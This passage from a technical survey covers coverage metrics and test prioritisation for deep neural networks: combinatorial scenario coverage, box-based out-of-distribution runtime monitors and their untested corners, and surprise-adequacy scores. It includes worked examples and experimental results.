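| Cloudy | empty | image 3 | empty | empty | image 3 |
| Rainy | empty | empty | image 2 | empty | image 2 |
| Stone | – | – | – | image 1 | empty |
| Mud | – | – | – | empty | image 3 |
| Tarmac | – | – | – | empty | image 2 |

The first two images fill 6 of the 21 cells, for a coverage of 29%. The third fills 3 more, raising coverage to 9/21, or 43%. No image could add more than 3, so image 3 was as good a choice as any. Nine well-chosen images can fill all 21 cells, whereas covering every full combination takes 18.

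To compute any of this, the tester has to know the weather, surface and road shape of every image. A simulator supplies that information, but recorded images have to be labelled with it before they can be ranked. This labelling is probably much less work than outlining every vehicle, but neuron coverage doesn't require it.

Scenario coverage is one of eight metrics in the same paper. Each relates to one or more of four attributes. Robustness is resistance to distortion and adversarial changes, and interpretability concerns what the network has learned. Completeness concerns whether the training data cover all important scenarios, and correctness concerns whether the network performs its task without errors.

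| Metric | What it measures | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | share of pairwise cells that the data fill | completeness, correctness |
| Neuron k-activation | share of on/off patterns over groups of k neurons | completeness, correctness |
| Neuron activation pattern | share of images from one scenario with an unusual number of active neurons | robustness, completeness, interpretability |
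| Adversarial confidence loss | average change in the network's output under the most harmful of several image alterations | robustness, correctness |
| Scenario-based degradation | performance by scenario, or performance discounted for missing scenarios | completeness, correctness |
| Interpretation precision | how much of the image area that decides the answer lies on the object | interpretability, correctness |
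| Occlusion sensitivity | how much of the object a small obstruction must not hide | robustness, interpretability |
| Weighted confusion | errors weighted by their severity | correctness |

Cheng and colleagues argue for these assignments but don't test them. The two coverage metrics are linked to correctness only indirectly, because a filled cell shows that the team has an image of, for example, a curvy road in the rain, but the network may still misread it. Weighted confusion comes closest to safety in the usual sense, since it gives the heaviest penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for background and one of the lightest for the reverse mistake. Chih-Hong Cheng, the paper's first author, later led the 2022 work that denies that coverage-based orderings relate directly to dependability.

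### Weights, impossible scenes and the cost of computing

Real lists of conditions are longer, and the number of full combinations grows exponentially with their length. With 20 conditions of three values each there are 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 full combinations. There are only 190 × 9 = 1,710 pairs of values, and 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 triples. (The paper on projection coverage prints 10,260 for the triples, which is 1,140 × 9.)

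The projection in the name means looking at only k of the conditions at a time. For each choice of k conditions, the tester sorts the images into cells, one for each combination of values. Experts also give every value a weight, and a cell requires as many images as the product of its weights. Then

k-projection coverage = Σ min(images present, images required) / Σ images required,

where both sums run over all possible cells. If rain has weight 3 and a curvy road has weight 2, the cell for curvy roads in the rain requires six images, and a seventh adds nothing. With every weight at 1 and no impossible cells, this is ordinary t-way coverage with t = k. Weights partly answer the worry that one image can't stand for a whole class. They express how important the experts think a condition is, which need not match how often it occurs in use.

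Some combinations of conditions are impossible, such as driving in the second lane of a one-lane road. Cheng and colleagues let experts write down such rules and remove the forbidden combinations from the denominator of the coverage score. In their demonstration, six conditions describe a road scene: weather, road shape, number of lanes, current lane, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. The conditions form 70 pairs of values, one of which is impossible. Starting from five images, the tool proposed six more scenes, and the 11 together covered the other 69 pairs. Covering every possible combination of all six conditions would take 72 images. The demonstration measures only coverage, so it does not show whether a vehicle detector would have failed on any of the six new scenes.

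The rules make coverage harder to compute. Finding the coverage of full combinations requires counting how many combinations the rules allow, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. When k is fixed, there are few enough cells to check each one for a possible scene that obeys the rules, which puts the problem in the easier class NP. Without rules, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of conditions.

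Choosing the next scene is harder than measuring coverage. For triples, even deciding whether any single scene would raise coverage by a given amount is NP-hard. The tool therefore uses an integer-programming solver, which picks one value for each condition to fill as many unfilled cells as it can. The tool then repeats this step. This is the coverage-additional method applied to all possible scenes instead of the images in a folder.

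### Conditions that nobody listed

Everything so far depends on someone naming the right conditions. Kuhn and colleagues discuss the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, a software failure that required only one condition, a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4's. A test set that used only Ariane 4's velocities could have reached 100% coverage of any order without revealing the failure. Cheng and colleagues expect domain experts to supply the conditions and concede that the experts' lists may be incomplete.

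A program can also find the conditions. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They divide each of the d dimensions of this latent space into k ranges that hold equal shares of the training images. Each combination of ranges is a cell, and a test set's manifold combination coverage is the share of the kᵈ cells that it reaches. In a two-dimensional example with ten ranges per dimension, 45 handwritten digits reached 34 of the 100 cells. Because the autoencoder can turn numbers back into images, a tester can see what belongs in an empty cell. Some of the empty cells in the example corresponded to 2s and 6s, which the researchers had deliberately left out.

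The measure doesn't involve the network under test, so it stays valid when developers retrain, whereas neuron coverage has to be measured again. But the measure covers full combinations of ranges, so the number of cells again becomes very large. The experiments used seven dimensions with five or six ranges each, giving 78,125 or 279,936 cells. A set of 10,000 tests can reach at most 13% of the smaller number.

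Byun and colleagues tested the criterion on three tasks with three networks each. They went through a large pool in random order, keeping an image only if it raised coverage, and counted how many of the selected images made the network fail. On digits, about 7–8% did, compared with 11% of a random selection. On CIFAR-10, the rate was about the same as for random selection. On steering from dashboard images, it was 31–65%, against 16–17% for random selection. With six ranges per dimension, the failure rate on steering was higher than for any neuron-based criterion, but with five, one setting of k-multisection coverage had a higher rate on one of the three networks. The driving pool came from different circumstances than the training images, so it contained more of the unusual images that the criterion favours. A high failure rate was only one of the aims. The selected driving images also matched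 the mix of steering angles in the training data better than a random selection did.

*Input Distribution Coverage* (2023) refines the idea. According to Guo and colleagues, it removes noisy latent dimensions, uses out-of-distribution detectors to filter out irrelevant inputs, and focuses on feasible combinations. Two other methods in their survey cover combinations of output labels, for classifiers that can give one image several labels. For example, a target might be a picture that contains both a dog and a bicycle.

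With a latent space, the tester does not have to name the operating conditions, but the space can only represent what varies in the autoencoder's training images. If none of those images shows snow, no dimension has to represent snow. The autoencoder may then place a snowy road in the same cell as a pale, overexposed one, and the report will show that cell as covered.

### Combinations missing from the training data

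All the measures above compare a test set with a list of possible combinations. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two data sets with each other instead. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write the measure as follows. If Tᵗ is the set of t-way value combinations in the test data and Sᵗ the set in the training data, then

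set-difference coverage = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|,

the share of the test data's combinations that the training data lack.

Suppose a network has trained on the three road images from the earlier example, and a test image shows (sunny, tarmac, curvy). Each of these values occurs in the training data, as does the pair (tarmac, curvy). The other two of its three pairs, (sunny, tarmac) and (sunny, curvy), are new, so the image scores 2/3. A second image, (sunny, stone, straight), scores 0. Ranking images by this score puts those least like the training data first, which brings combinatorial testing close to measuring distance.

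Cody and colleagues checked whether the unfamiliar images are harder. They trained a network on 9,000 upright MNIST digits, then rotated copies of these digits and of 1,000 others by up to 90 degrees. They described every image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and which of 25 regions it falls into on a map made with an autoencoder. They then split the rotated images into those with at least one new pair of factor values and those with none.

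| Rotation | Images with no new pair | Accuracy | Images with a new pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

At every angle, the network did worse on images with a new pair, so a tester who labels these first will find failures faster than one who labels at random. But the benefit is small if the test data resemble the training data. At 15 degrees, the 161 images with a new pair contain about 30 failures, and the other 9,839 contain nearly 400, more than nine-tenths of the total.

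The results depended on the choice of factors. The researchers found no correlation between coverage and error when they left out the map region, the only factor that depended much on rotation. Using the region alone also worked poorly. When they counted every image in a region as new if any image there was new, most of the gap in accuracy disappeared, and at 75 and 90 degrees it reversed.

The measure is also limited as a way to rank tests. Two of its four factors, the digit and the closed loop, come from the correct label, so a tester can't compute the score for an unlabelled image. The network's prediction could replace the digit, but it is least reliable on the images that matter. Across whole data sets, the share of test combinations missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of training combinations missing from the test data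 tracked accuracy closely, rising from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that new combinations cause networks to fail. The pattern may only mean that strongly rotated digits occupy a smaller part of the map.

Cody and colleagues nevertheless present their results as a refutation of Li, Ma, Xu and Cao, who in 2019 reported no correlation between structural coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs. Li and colleagues were writing about neurons and layers, and argued that most possible combinations of neuron states belong to adversarial inputs and few to natural ones. A correlation over four hand-picked input factors doesn't contradict that, but it does support measuring coverage relative to real data instead of everything possible.

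Although images with new pairs exposed failures, further training on them alone didn't improve accuracy on rotated digits, and mixing them into a random sample made the sample less useful for training. Sampling from the regions that contained such images did help. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) also uses set differences, comparing the unlabelled data with the labelled data to choose what to label for training.

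A set difference is a coarse proxy for distance because it treats a pair that occurs once in the training data the same as one that occurs ten thousand times, even though the network has trained far more on the second. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) have drafted an extension that takes frequency into account. The boundaries between cells also introduce error. If a tester sorts rainfall into light and heavy, two nearly identical drizzles can fall into different categories, while a steady rain and a cloudburst both count as heavy.

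## Testing where a monitor accepts inputs but no training data lies

Set-difference coverage finds combinations of conditions that the training data lack, but somebody has to name the conditions first. A tester could instead look for gaps among the network's own feature vectors. Any training set leaves most of the space of possible activations empty, though, so the tester has to decide which gaps matter. Many systems run a monitor alongside the network, a safety mechanism that warns when an input looks unlike the training data. Cheng and colleagues, in the 2022 paper that criticises coverage-based orderings for not being "property-oriented", propose first testing the gaps where the monitor gives no warning.

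### How a box monitor works

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) build such a monitor from the activations of one or more layers. They run the training images through the network, group the feature vectors of the correctly classified images by class, and then cluster similar vectors within each class. For each cluster, they record the lowest and highest activation of every neuron. These intervals form a box, which for two neurons is a rectangle. In use, the monitor accepts an input if its feature vector lies in a box belonging to the predicted class. Otherwise it warns that the input may be of an unknown kind.

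Boxes are crude but quick to check, requiring only two comparisons per neuron. The monitor for MNIST took about 2 seconds to check 10,000 images across four layers. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) considered more flexible shapes such as polyhedra but used boxes because the alternatives are harder to store, build and check. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons, which also constrain each pair of neurons. An octagon monitor on one layer took 121 seconds, caught fewer unknown inputs and raised more false warnings than the box monitor on four layers.

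Box monitors usually include a small buffer, δ. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) subtracts δ from the lowest recorded activation and adds it to the highest, so inputs slightly outside the recorded range still pass. In the 2022 paper, δ is instead the width of a strip along the inside of each face of the box. For every neuron, at least one training vector must lie in the lower strip and at least one in the upper, which keeps the box fairly tight.

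Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two neurons. One of their boxes runs from 0 to 1 for the first neuron and from 2 to 3 for the second, with δ = 0.15. It holds five training vectors: (0.1, 2.9), (0.3, 2.6), (0.6, 2.3), (0.8, 2.8) and (0.9, 2.1). A corner of the box is a region where every neuron is in its lower or upper strip, so this box has four:

| Corner | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Training vector inside |
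|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0 to 0.15 | 2 to 2.15 | none |
| Bottom right | 0.85 to 1 | 2 to 2.15 | (0.9, 2.1) |
| Top left | 0 to 0.15 | 2.85 to 3 | (0.1, 2.9) |
| Top right | 0.85 to 1 | 2.85 to 3 | none |

A corner is supported if it contains a training vector and unsupported otherwise. The monitor does not distinguish between the two. It accepts (0.05, 2.05) in the bottom left corner, which is 0.60 from the nearest training vector, but rejects (1.05, 2.1), which is only 0.15 from a training vector.

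### Why test there first

A box monitor accepts every input that its developers used to build it. It can also accept other inputs, and Henzinger and colleagues concede that a vector inside a box may not belong to the box's class. They suggest running a second kind of detector in parallel.

Cheng and colleagues think testing should start in the parts of the boxes that contain no training data. If the network gives a wrong answer outside the boxes, the monitor raises a warning and the rest of the system can react, for instance by slowing the car. Close to the training data, the network has at least learned from similar examples. In an empty part of a box, the network has to extrapolate, and the monitor raises no warning if the answer is wrong. Tests there look for this specific danger, which gives them the direct relation to dependability that Cheng and colleagues find missing in coverage.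 Their criticism applies to neuron coverage, sign-sign coverage, and coverage of combinations of neurons or of named conditions. For example, an engineer who learns that no test has switched on neuron 17 still doesn't know whether the monitor would catch a mistake made when it is on.

The argument is strongest when engineers use the monitor as part of a safety proof. In the approach that Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe, engineers analyse only the layers after the monitored one, because proving the whole network safe for every possible camera image is too hard. They try to prove that no feature vector in the box leads to an unsafe output, and rely on the monitor to reject everything outside it. The proof must hold for the entire box, so a single unsafe vector in a corner without data would make it fail. Testing the corners can find such vectors with little computation.

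The contrast with coverage is less clear-cut than the 2022 paper suggests. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents a toolbox for building safety arguments about driving software. Its argument uses coverage of road conditions as evidence that the data are complete, and a monitor as evidence about the network in operation, so coverage does bear on dependability there. The 2022 paper's criticism is better read as a claim about ranking tests, namely that a test that fills an empty cell in a coverage table is not especially likely to reveal an unsafe answer. Experiments are needed to show whether a test is more likely to do so if it comes from a part of the monitor's accepted region that contains no training data.

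### Too many corners

Each neuron can be in its lower or its upper strip, so a box over d neurons has 2ᵈ corners, and k boxes have k·2ᵈ. Cheng and colleagues monitored 40 neurons in their digit classifier, so a single box has about 1.1 trillion corners. A feature vector can lie in at most one of them, so the 60,000 MNIST training images can fall in at most one corner in 18 million. Their traffic-sign classifier had 84 monitored neurons, which gives about 2 × 10²⁵ corners per box.

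Nearly every corner is therefore unsupported, so that label alone doesn't help decide what to test. As a second criterion, Cheng and colleagues prefer corners that are far from all the training data. They measure this distance by turning each feature vector into a string of bits.

The tester picks a number φ of at least 2 and divides each neuron's interval into φ + 1 levels. The lower strip is level 0 and the upper strip is level φ. The stretch between them is split evenly into φ − 1 levels. The code for level i consists of φ − i zeros followed by i ones. For φ = 3 the codes are:

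| Level | Part of the neuron's interval | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lower strip | 000 |
| 1 | lower half of the middle | 001 |
| 2 | upper half of the middle | 011 |
| 3 | upper strip | 111 |

Writing the neurons' codes one after another gives the code of the whole vector. A corner's code contains only blocks of 000 and 111.

The number of positions in which two strings of equal length differ is their Hamming distance. With this code it has a simple meaning. Moving up one level turns exactly one 0 into a 1, and no later move turns it back, so the codes for levels i and j differ in exactly |i − j| places. Adding this up over the neurons gives

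Hamming distance = |i₁ − j₁| + |i₂ − j₂| + … + |i_d − j_d|,

where i₁, …, i_d and j₁, …, j_d are the levels of the two vectors. The distance is the number of steps on the grid that separate them.

Ordinary binary numbers would label the four levels 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the neighbouring levels 1 and 2 would differ in two bits, as many as the lowest and highest levels. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan mention this loss of physical meaning as a drawback of earlier monitors that used several bits per neuron. The φ-bit code avoids it but needs longer strings.

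Grid steps are still a rough measure of distance, because steps vary in length. In the two-neuron box with φ = 3, the training vector (0.8, 2.8) is two steps from the top right corner but only 0.07 away from it. The vector (0.49, 2.1) is one step from the bottom left corner but 0.34 away from it.

### Subtracting the training data

A list of a trillion strings is too long to store, so Cheng and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, a graph for checking whether a string belongs to a set. A program starts at the top and reads the string one bit at a time, following the branch for 0 or 1 until it reaches "yes" or "no". Branches that lead to the same remaining decisions share the rest of the graph.

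The set of all corners shows how much space this saves. With φ = 3, a string is a corner if each neuron's three bits are equal. For each neuron, the diagram needs one node for the first bit and two each for the second and third, because those bits must match the first, which can be 0 or 1. Both branches then lead to the same node for the next neuron. Forty neurons take 200 nodes, which together represent all 1.1 trillion corners.

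Programs can also combine two diagrams into a third without listing any strings. The algorithm uses this in four steps:

1. Encode the feature vector of every training input and collect the strings in one diagram.
2. Build the diagram of all corners and subtract the training strings, which leaves the unsupported corners.
3. Enlarge the training set to include every string within Hamming distance Δ, a number the tester chooses.
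4. Subtract the enlarged set from the unsupported corners.

Every corner that remains is at least Δ + 1 steps from every training vector.

Step 3 ignores one bit at a time. If the program ignores the first bit of 011000, the result stands for both 011000 and 111000. Doing this for each of the six bits and merging the results gives the original string and the six strings that differ from it in one bit. Repeating the procedure Δ times gives every string that differs from the original in at most Δ bits.

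The paper's worked example has two neurons and φ = 3. Training vectors occupy the corners 000000 and 111111, so the unsupported corners are 111000 and 000111. Two other training vectors have the codes 011000 and 011111. Their distances to the unsupported corners are:

| Unsupported corner | Levels | Steps to 011000 (levels 2 and 0) | Steps to 011111 (levels 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111000 | 3 and 0 | 1 | 4 |
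| 000111 | 0 and 3 | 5 | 2 |

The training vectors in the supported corners are three steps from both 111000 and 000111, so they don't affect the result. The training vector nearest to 111000 is one step away, and the one nearest to 000111 is two steps away. With Δ = 1, the algorithm drops 111000 and keeps 000111 as the corner to test.

The output is an unordered set of corners. A tester can rank them by raising Δ until only a few remain and testing those first. A low Δ excludes very few corners in a layer of realistic size. With φ = 3 and 40 neurons, at most 41 corners lie within three steps of any one training vector: its own corner, if it is in one, and the 40 corners that differ from that one in a single neuron. Requiring a distance of more than three steps from all 60,000 training images therefore eliminates at most about 2.5 million of the 1.1 trillion corners. Corners are on average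 60 steps from any given training vector.

Decision diagrams can also grow too large. Their size depends heavily on the order in which they test the bits, and finding the best order is NP-complete. When Henzinger and colleagues tried an earlier diagram-based monitor with one bit per neuron, it exhausted 8 gigabytes of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless applied their method to a layer of that size. A tester who only wants to rank a sample of corners could skip the diagram. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a monitor that stores all the training strings in a plain table and counts the differing bits on a graphics processor. The same calculation would give the distance from any proposed corner to its nearest training vector.

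### When boxes overlap

When a monitor has several boxes, a corner of one may lie inside another. Cheng and colleagues therefore check the outermost point of each corner the algorithm proposes against every other box. If the point is more than δ inside another box in every dimension, they discard the corner. This takes about k·d comparisons per proposed corner.

The rule assumes that the inside of the other box is well supplied with training data, which is the assumption the method was meant to check. Suppose an unsupported corner of box 1 lies in the middle of box 2, where box 2 has no training vectors either. The monitor accepts inputs in that region, and the network extrapolates. But the rule removes the corner from box 1's list, and the region isn't a corner of box 2, so nobody tests it.

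The same limitation affects a single box, because the algorithm considers only corners and misses any gap in the middle. Corners also make up a tiny part of a box with many dimensions. If the two strips take up 30% of each neuron's interval, as in the two-neuron example, all the corners of a 40-neuron box together occupy 0.3⁴⁰ of its volume, or about one part in 10²¹. Nearly all of the empty space that the monitor accepts is outside the corners, including places where 39 neurons are at an extreme and one is not.

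### What the network did in the corners

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers, one for MNIST digits and one for GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. They applied the monitor to the second-to-last layer of each. For each network, they drew ten random feature vectors from each of 1,000 unsupported corners, fed these 10,000 vectors into the rest of the network, and recorded the class probabilities.

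In the distribution reported for MNIST, the network gave a high probability to one class for samples from many corners that were more than three steps from the training data. Cheng and colleagues take this as confirmation that the network is overconfident where it has no training data.

High confidence in a corner doesn't show that the network failed, because a feature vector drawn from a corner comes from no image and so has no correct answer. The experiment also didn't measure confidence at random points elsewhere in the box or compare corner tests with tests chosen by coverage. Networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs anyway. When Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan gave a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, it assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to some digit for about 4,000 of them.

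Simple geometry may explain part of the result. Only the output layer follows the monitored second-to-last layer, so each class score is a weighted sum of the monitored activations, and so is the difference between two scores. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum over a box at one of the corners, and large differences between scores produce high probabilities. One would therefore expect many confident answers in the corners even if the training data played no role, so a comparison with corners that contain training data would have been informative.

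Henzinger and colleagues' monitor checks an input only against the boxes of the class that the network predicts. If a vector lies in an unsupported corner of a box for the digit 3 and the network predicts 7, the monitor rejects the vector unless it also lies in a box for 7. The simplified definition in the 2022 paper accepts a vector that lies in any box, whatever the prediction. A monitor with separate boxes for each class would therefore warn about some of the unsafe cases that this definition allows.

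Nearly all the tests in the experiment were feature vectors. Cheng and colleagues also made some images by altering existing ones until their feature vectors approached a chosen corner, and in one case the network's answer changed from a correct 1 to a 4. This shows that such tests exist, but not how often the network fails on natural inputs. The method also produces new tests instead of ranking the images a tester already has.

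### Retraining the last layers

The second half of the method changes the network. For an input in an unsupported corner, Cheng and colleagues want the network's output to be uncertain, with about the same probability for every class, such as 1/10 each for ten classes.

Retraining the whole network would change the feature vectors and invalidate the monitor's boxes. The repair therefore freezes every layer up to the monitored one and retrains only the later layers. The new training set contains the feature vectors of all the original training inputs, with their usual labels, and the vectors sampled from the corners, each labelled with equal probabilities for all classes. Because the sampled vectors go directly into the later layers, the repair needs no images or human labels for the corners.

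On MNIST, the retrained network gave the corner samples a confidence of about 1/10. Retraining barely changed accuracy, which fell from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training data (about 60 more mistakes in 60,000 images) and rose from 98.8% to 98.84% on the test data (four more correct answers in 10,000). Cheng and colleagues add that a confidence close to 1/10 now provides a second way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

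The warning helps only if another component acts on it. The classifier still outputs a class when all ten are almost equally likely, and a system that reads only the top class will use what is practically a guess.

The result also doesn't show whether the repair works beyond the corners that the researchers had already examined, about one in a billion of those in the box. Accuracy figures can't show whether the network has become less confident about ordinary digits, because they depend only on which class scores highest. It could have, since an output layer for 40 activations and ten classes has only 400 weights and ten constants to adjust, and a change that evens out the scores in many corners may also even them out elsewhere. If ordinary digits also drew a confidence near 1/10, low confidence would be useless as a warning sign.

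A more direct remedy for a monitor that accepts too much is to make it stricter. The decision diagram already contains the codes of all the training vectors, so the monitor could reject any input whose code is too far from all of them. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed a monitor of this kind in 2019, with one bit per neuron. The stricter monitor would warn about unsupported corners and many of the gaps between them. It would also need more memory and probably give more false warnings, since it would reject correct but unusual inputs too. In a milder version, suggested as future work in the 2022 paper, engineers would add boxes to cut away unrealistic corners.

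### Box monitors since 2022

Later research on box monitors has mostly focused on building and applying them. *BAM* (2024) applied them to object detectors, networks that find and name several objects in a picture. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) applied them to language models fine-tuned for a specialized field, to filter out questions beyond the model's competence. It places the boxes on the LoRA layers, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged.

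The work most relevant to empty corners is *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* by Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026). They use many small boxes, setting the number per class to the square root of the number of training images in that class, which is about 70 for CIFAR-10's 5,000 images per class. They argue that a box around a tight cluster contains less empty volume than one box around everything.

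The two-neuron example has a second box besides the one described above, running from 2 to 3 for the first neuron and from 0 to 1 for the second. A single box around all the data would run from 0 to 3 for both neurons and have an area of 9, while the two small boxes have a combined area of 2. But using two boxes raises the number of corners from four to eight. The number of unsupported corners is a poor measure of how much empty space a monitor accepts, because it can rise when the monitor improves.

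Yahiaoui and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no decision with a score. One version counts how many monitored values fall outside their intervals, using whichever box of the predicted class gives the lowest count. They evaluate it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, this version reached 94.5%, against 93.0% for a method that stores training vectors and measures the distance to the nearest ones. When the unfamiliar images were closer to the training data, both reached about 90.7%.

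Smaller boxes can make detection worse when data are scarce. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, detection of the unfamiliar images more similar to the training data became slightly worse with more boxes. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to noise, since the highest and lowest values in a small cluster depend on a few images. Their basic score reached 77.5% on that task, compared with 80.2% for the nearest-neighbour method.

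The graded score doesn't solve the problem that Cheng and colleagues raised. Every point inside a box scores 0, so a vector in a corner without training data gets the same score as a training vector. Smaller boxes leave less room for such corners, but the monitor still can't distinguish them from regions with data.

Enlarging the boxes can also add empty space. Henzinger and colleagues enlarged every box by 10% for GTSRB to avoid false warnings, because many classes had too few images to fill out the boxes. In a layer of 84 neurons, widening a box by 10% in every dimension multiplies its volume by about 3,000.

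Three of the four researchers behind the 2022 paper later applied the idea of repair to object detectors. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) retrains detectors on images of things that resemble the target objects but don't belong to any target class, so that the detectors learn to treat them as background. On the driving dataset BDD-100K, this reduced false detections on unfamiliar images by 91% for a detector of the widely used YOLO type. As in the earlier repair, the aim is to make the network less confident just beyond its training data. But the training examples are now pictures, and the researchers count actual mistakes on other pictures, so the evidence is much closer to a count of failures in use. Because the experiment didn't involve corners, it supports retraining near the edge of the data more than it supports ranking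 tests by corners.

Wu and colleagues also found errors in the standard benchmarks for this task. Up to 13% of the objects in the supposedly unfamiliar test images belonged to classes that the detector had been trained to find. When the detector correctly reported a car in such an image, the benchmark counted it as a false detection, so earlier methods looked worse than they were.

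## Ranking inputs by their distance from the training data

Testers usually start with unlabelled images. The corner method can't rank these, but the reasoning behind it still applies. To rank them without labels, the tester runs the network on each image, records the feature vector, and measures how far that vector is from the feature vectors of the training data. The tester then labels the farthest images first.

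Kim and colleagues introduced this kind of score in 2018 and called it surprise adequacy. Its variants measure distance differently and can rank the same images in different orders.

### Three ways to measure surprise

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how sparse the training data are around a new input. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped hill on every training vector and takes the average height of all the hills at the new vector. If a(x) is the feature vector of input x, T the training set and K_H a hill of width H, then

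f(x) = (1/|T|) · Σ K_H(a(x) − a(t)), summed over all t in T, and

LSA(x) = −log f(x).

Suppose a layer has one neuron, three training inputs have activations of 1, 2 and 3, and the density estimate is the average of standard normal curves centered on those activations. A new input with an activation of 2 has a density of 0.294 and an LSA of 1.22. One with an activation of 6 has a density of 0.0015 and an LSA of 6.49.

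Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) applies only to classifiers. Let x_a be the nearest training input that the network assigns to the same class as x, and let x_b be the training input nearest to x_a that the network assigns to any other class. Then

DSA(x) = (distance from x to x_a) / (distance from x_a to x_b).

| Input | Distance from x to x_a | Distance from x_a to x_b | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
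| A | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

B is three times as far from its nearest neighbour as A, but the two have the same DSA. C is half as far from its nearest neighbour as B but scores three times as high, because its neighbour lies close to another class. Plain distance would rank them B, C, A. Because DSA is a ratio, it also reflects how close a class boundary is. Kim and colleagues intended this, since they consider inputs near a boundary more valuable as tests.

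DSA is a rough guide to the boundary, though, because it measures the gap between classes from x_a and not from the new input. For example, if x_a is at 0 on a line and x_b is at 4, an input at 2 is two units from the other class, while an input at −2 is six units from it. Both inputs score 0.5 if x_a is their nearest same-class neighbour.

Both scores require comparisons with a large number of training vectors. In the Hyundai study of road images, Kim and colleagues replaced those comparisons with a summary of each class: its mean feature vector μ and its matrix S of variances and covariances. Mahalanobis distance surprise adequacy (MDSA) is

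MDSA(x) = √((a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)).

MDSA is an input's distance from the class's centre, measured in units of the class's spread. If two uncorrelated neurons have standard deviations of 1 and 3, an input 3 units from the centre along the first neuron scores 3, and an input 3 units away along the second scores 1. On Hyundai's images, MDSA ordered inputs almost exactly as LSA did, with a rank correlation above 0.98 for every class, and took far less computation.

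However, MDSA can mislead because it uses a single centre for each class. For example, some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others without. If the network's feature vectors for the two styles form separate clusters, their mean may lie in the empty space between them, and MDSA would give an input there a score near 0. LSA would give that input a high score if the kernels in its density estimate were narrow enough.

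### Choosing a layer and a comparison group

Testers usually take the feature vectors from a late layer. The usual reason, given in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), is that later layers process higher-level features of the input. Late layers can also require fewer computing resources. Byun and colleagues used only the last one or two layers because the vectors from earlier ones were too long for their hardware.

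The evidence for late layers is mixed. Kim and colleagues checked how well surprise in each layer separated ordinary test images from adversarial ones made with five attacks. On CIFAR-10, LSA reached an AUROC of 93.31% for FGSM in an early layer but only 59.28% in the deepest layer, where random guessing would give 50%. For BIM-B, the same early layer reached 78.89% and the deepest 99.60%. DSA did best in the deepest layer for three of the five attacks. In one case on MNIST, LSA in the last hidden layer scored 37.96%, so the adversarial images tended to look less surprising than the ordinary ones. A tester who doesn't know what kind of unusual input to expect can't pick the best layer in advance.

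For classifiers, Kim and colleagues compare a new input only with training inputs that the network assigns to the same class. A sloppy 4 that the network classifies as a 9 may lie near many training 4s but still be unusual when compared only with 9s. The comparison depends on the network's prediction, and it misses a wrong prediction if the input's feature vector lies deep among those of the wrong class.

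Scores from different classes may also have different scales. A tester who merges raw scores from all classes into one list may label mostly one class because its scores are higher. Because each Hyundai image contains several classes, Kim and colleagues standardised the scores within each class, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, before averaging them into a score for the image.

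### Most surprising first, or a range of surprise

One of the two ways a tester can use these scores is to rank inputs by raw surprise, highest first. The networks were less accurate on the most surprising MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images than on random ones.

The ranking can also help decide which images to leave unlabelled, and Hyundai's engineers wanted to know how many they could skip. Kim and colleagues scored the network's output by dividing the overlap between the area it marked and the correct area by the total area the two covered. When they skipped the least surprising half of the images, fewer than 5% of the skipped ones scored below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. This halves the labelling cost, but the few failures among the skipped images go unnoticed, and they occur on scenes that resemble the training data.

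Surprise coverage uses the scores differently. The tester picks an upper bound U and divides the range from 0 to U into n equal intervals. Then

surprise coverage = (intervals that contain the score of at least one test) / n.

Suppose U = 2, with four intervals, and five images have DSA scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.8 and 2.6. The images fall in three of the four intervals, so coverage is 75%. A tester who can label only three images and ranks them by raw surprise would pick 2.6, 1.8 and 0.9. To maximize coverage, the tester would pick 1.8, 0.9 and either 0.2 or 0.4. The image at 2.6 ranks first by surprise but adds nothing to coverage because its score is above U.

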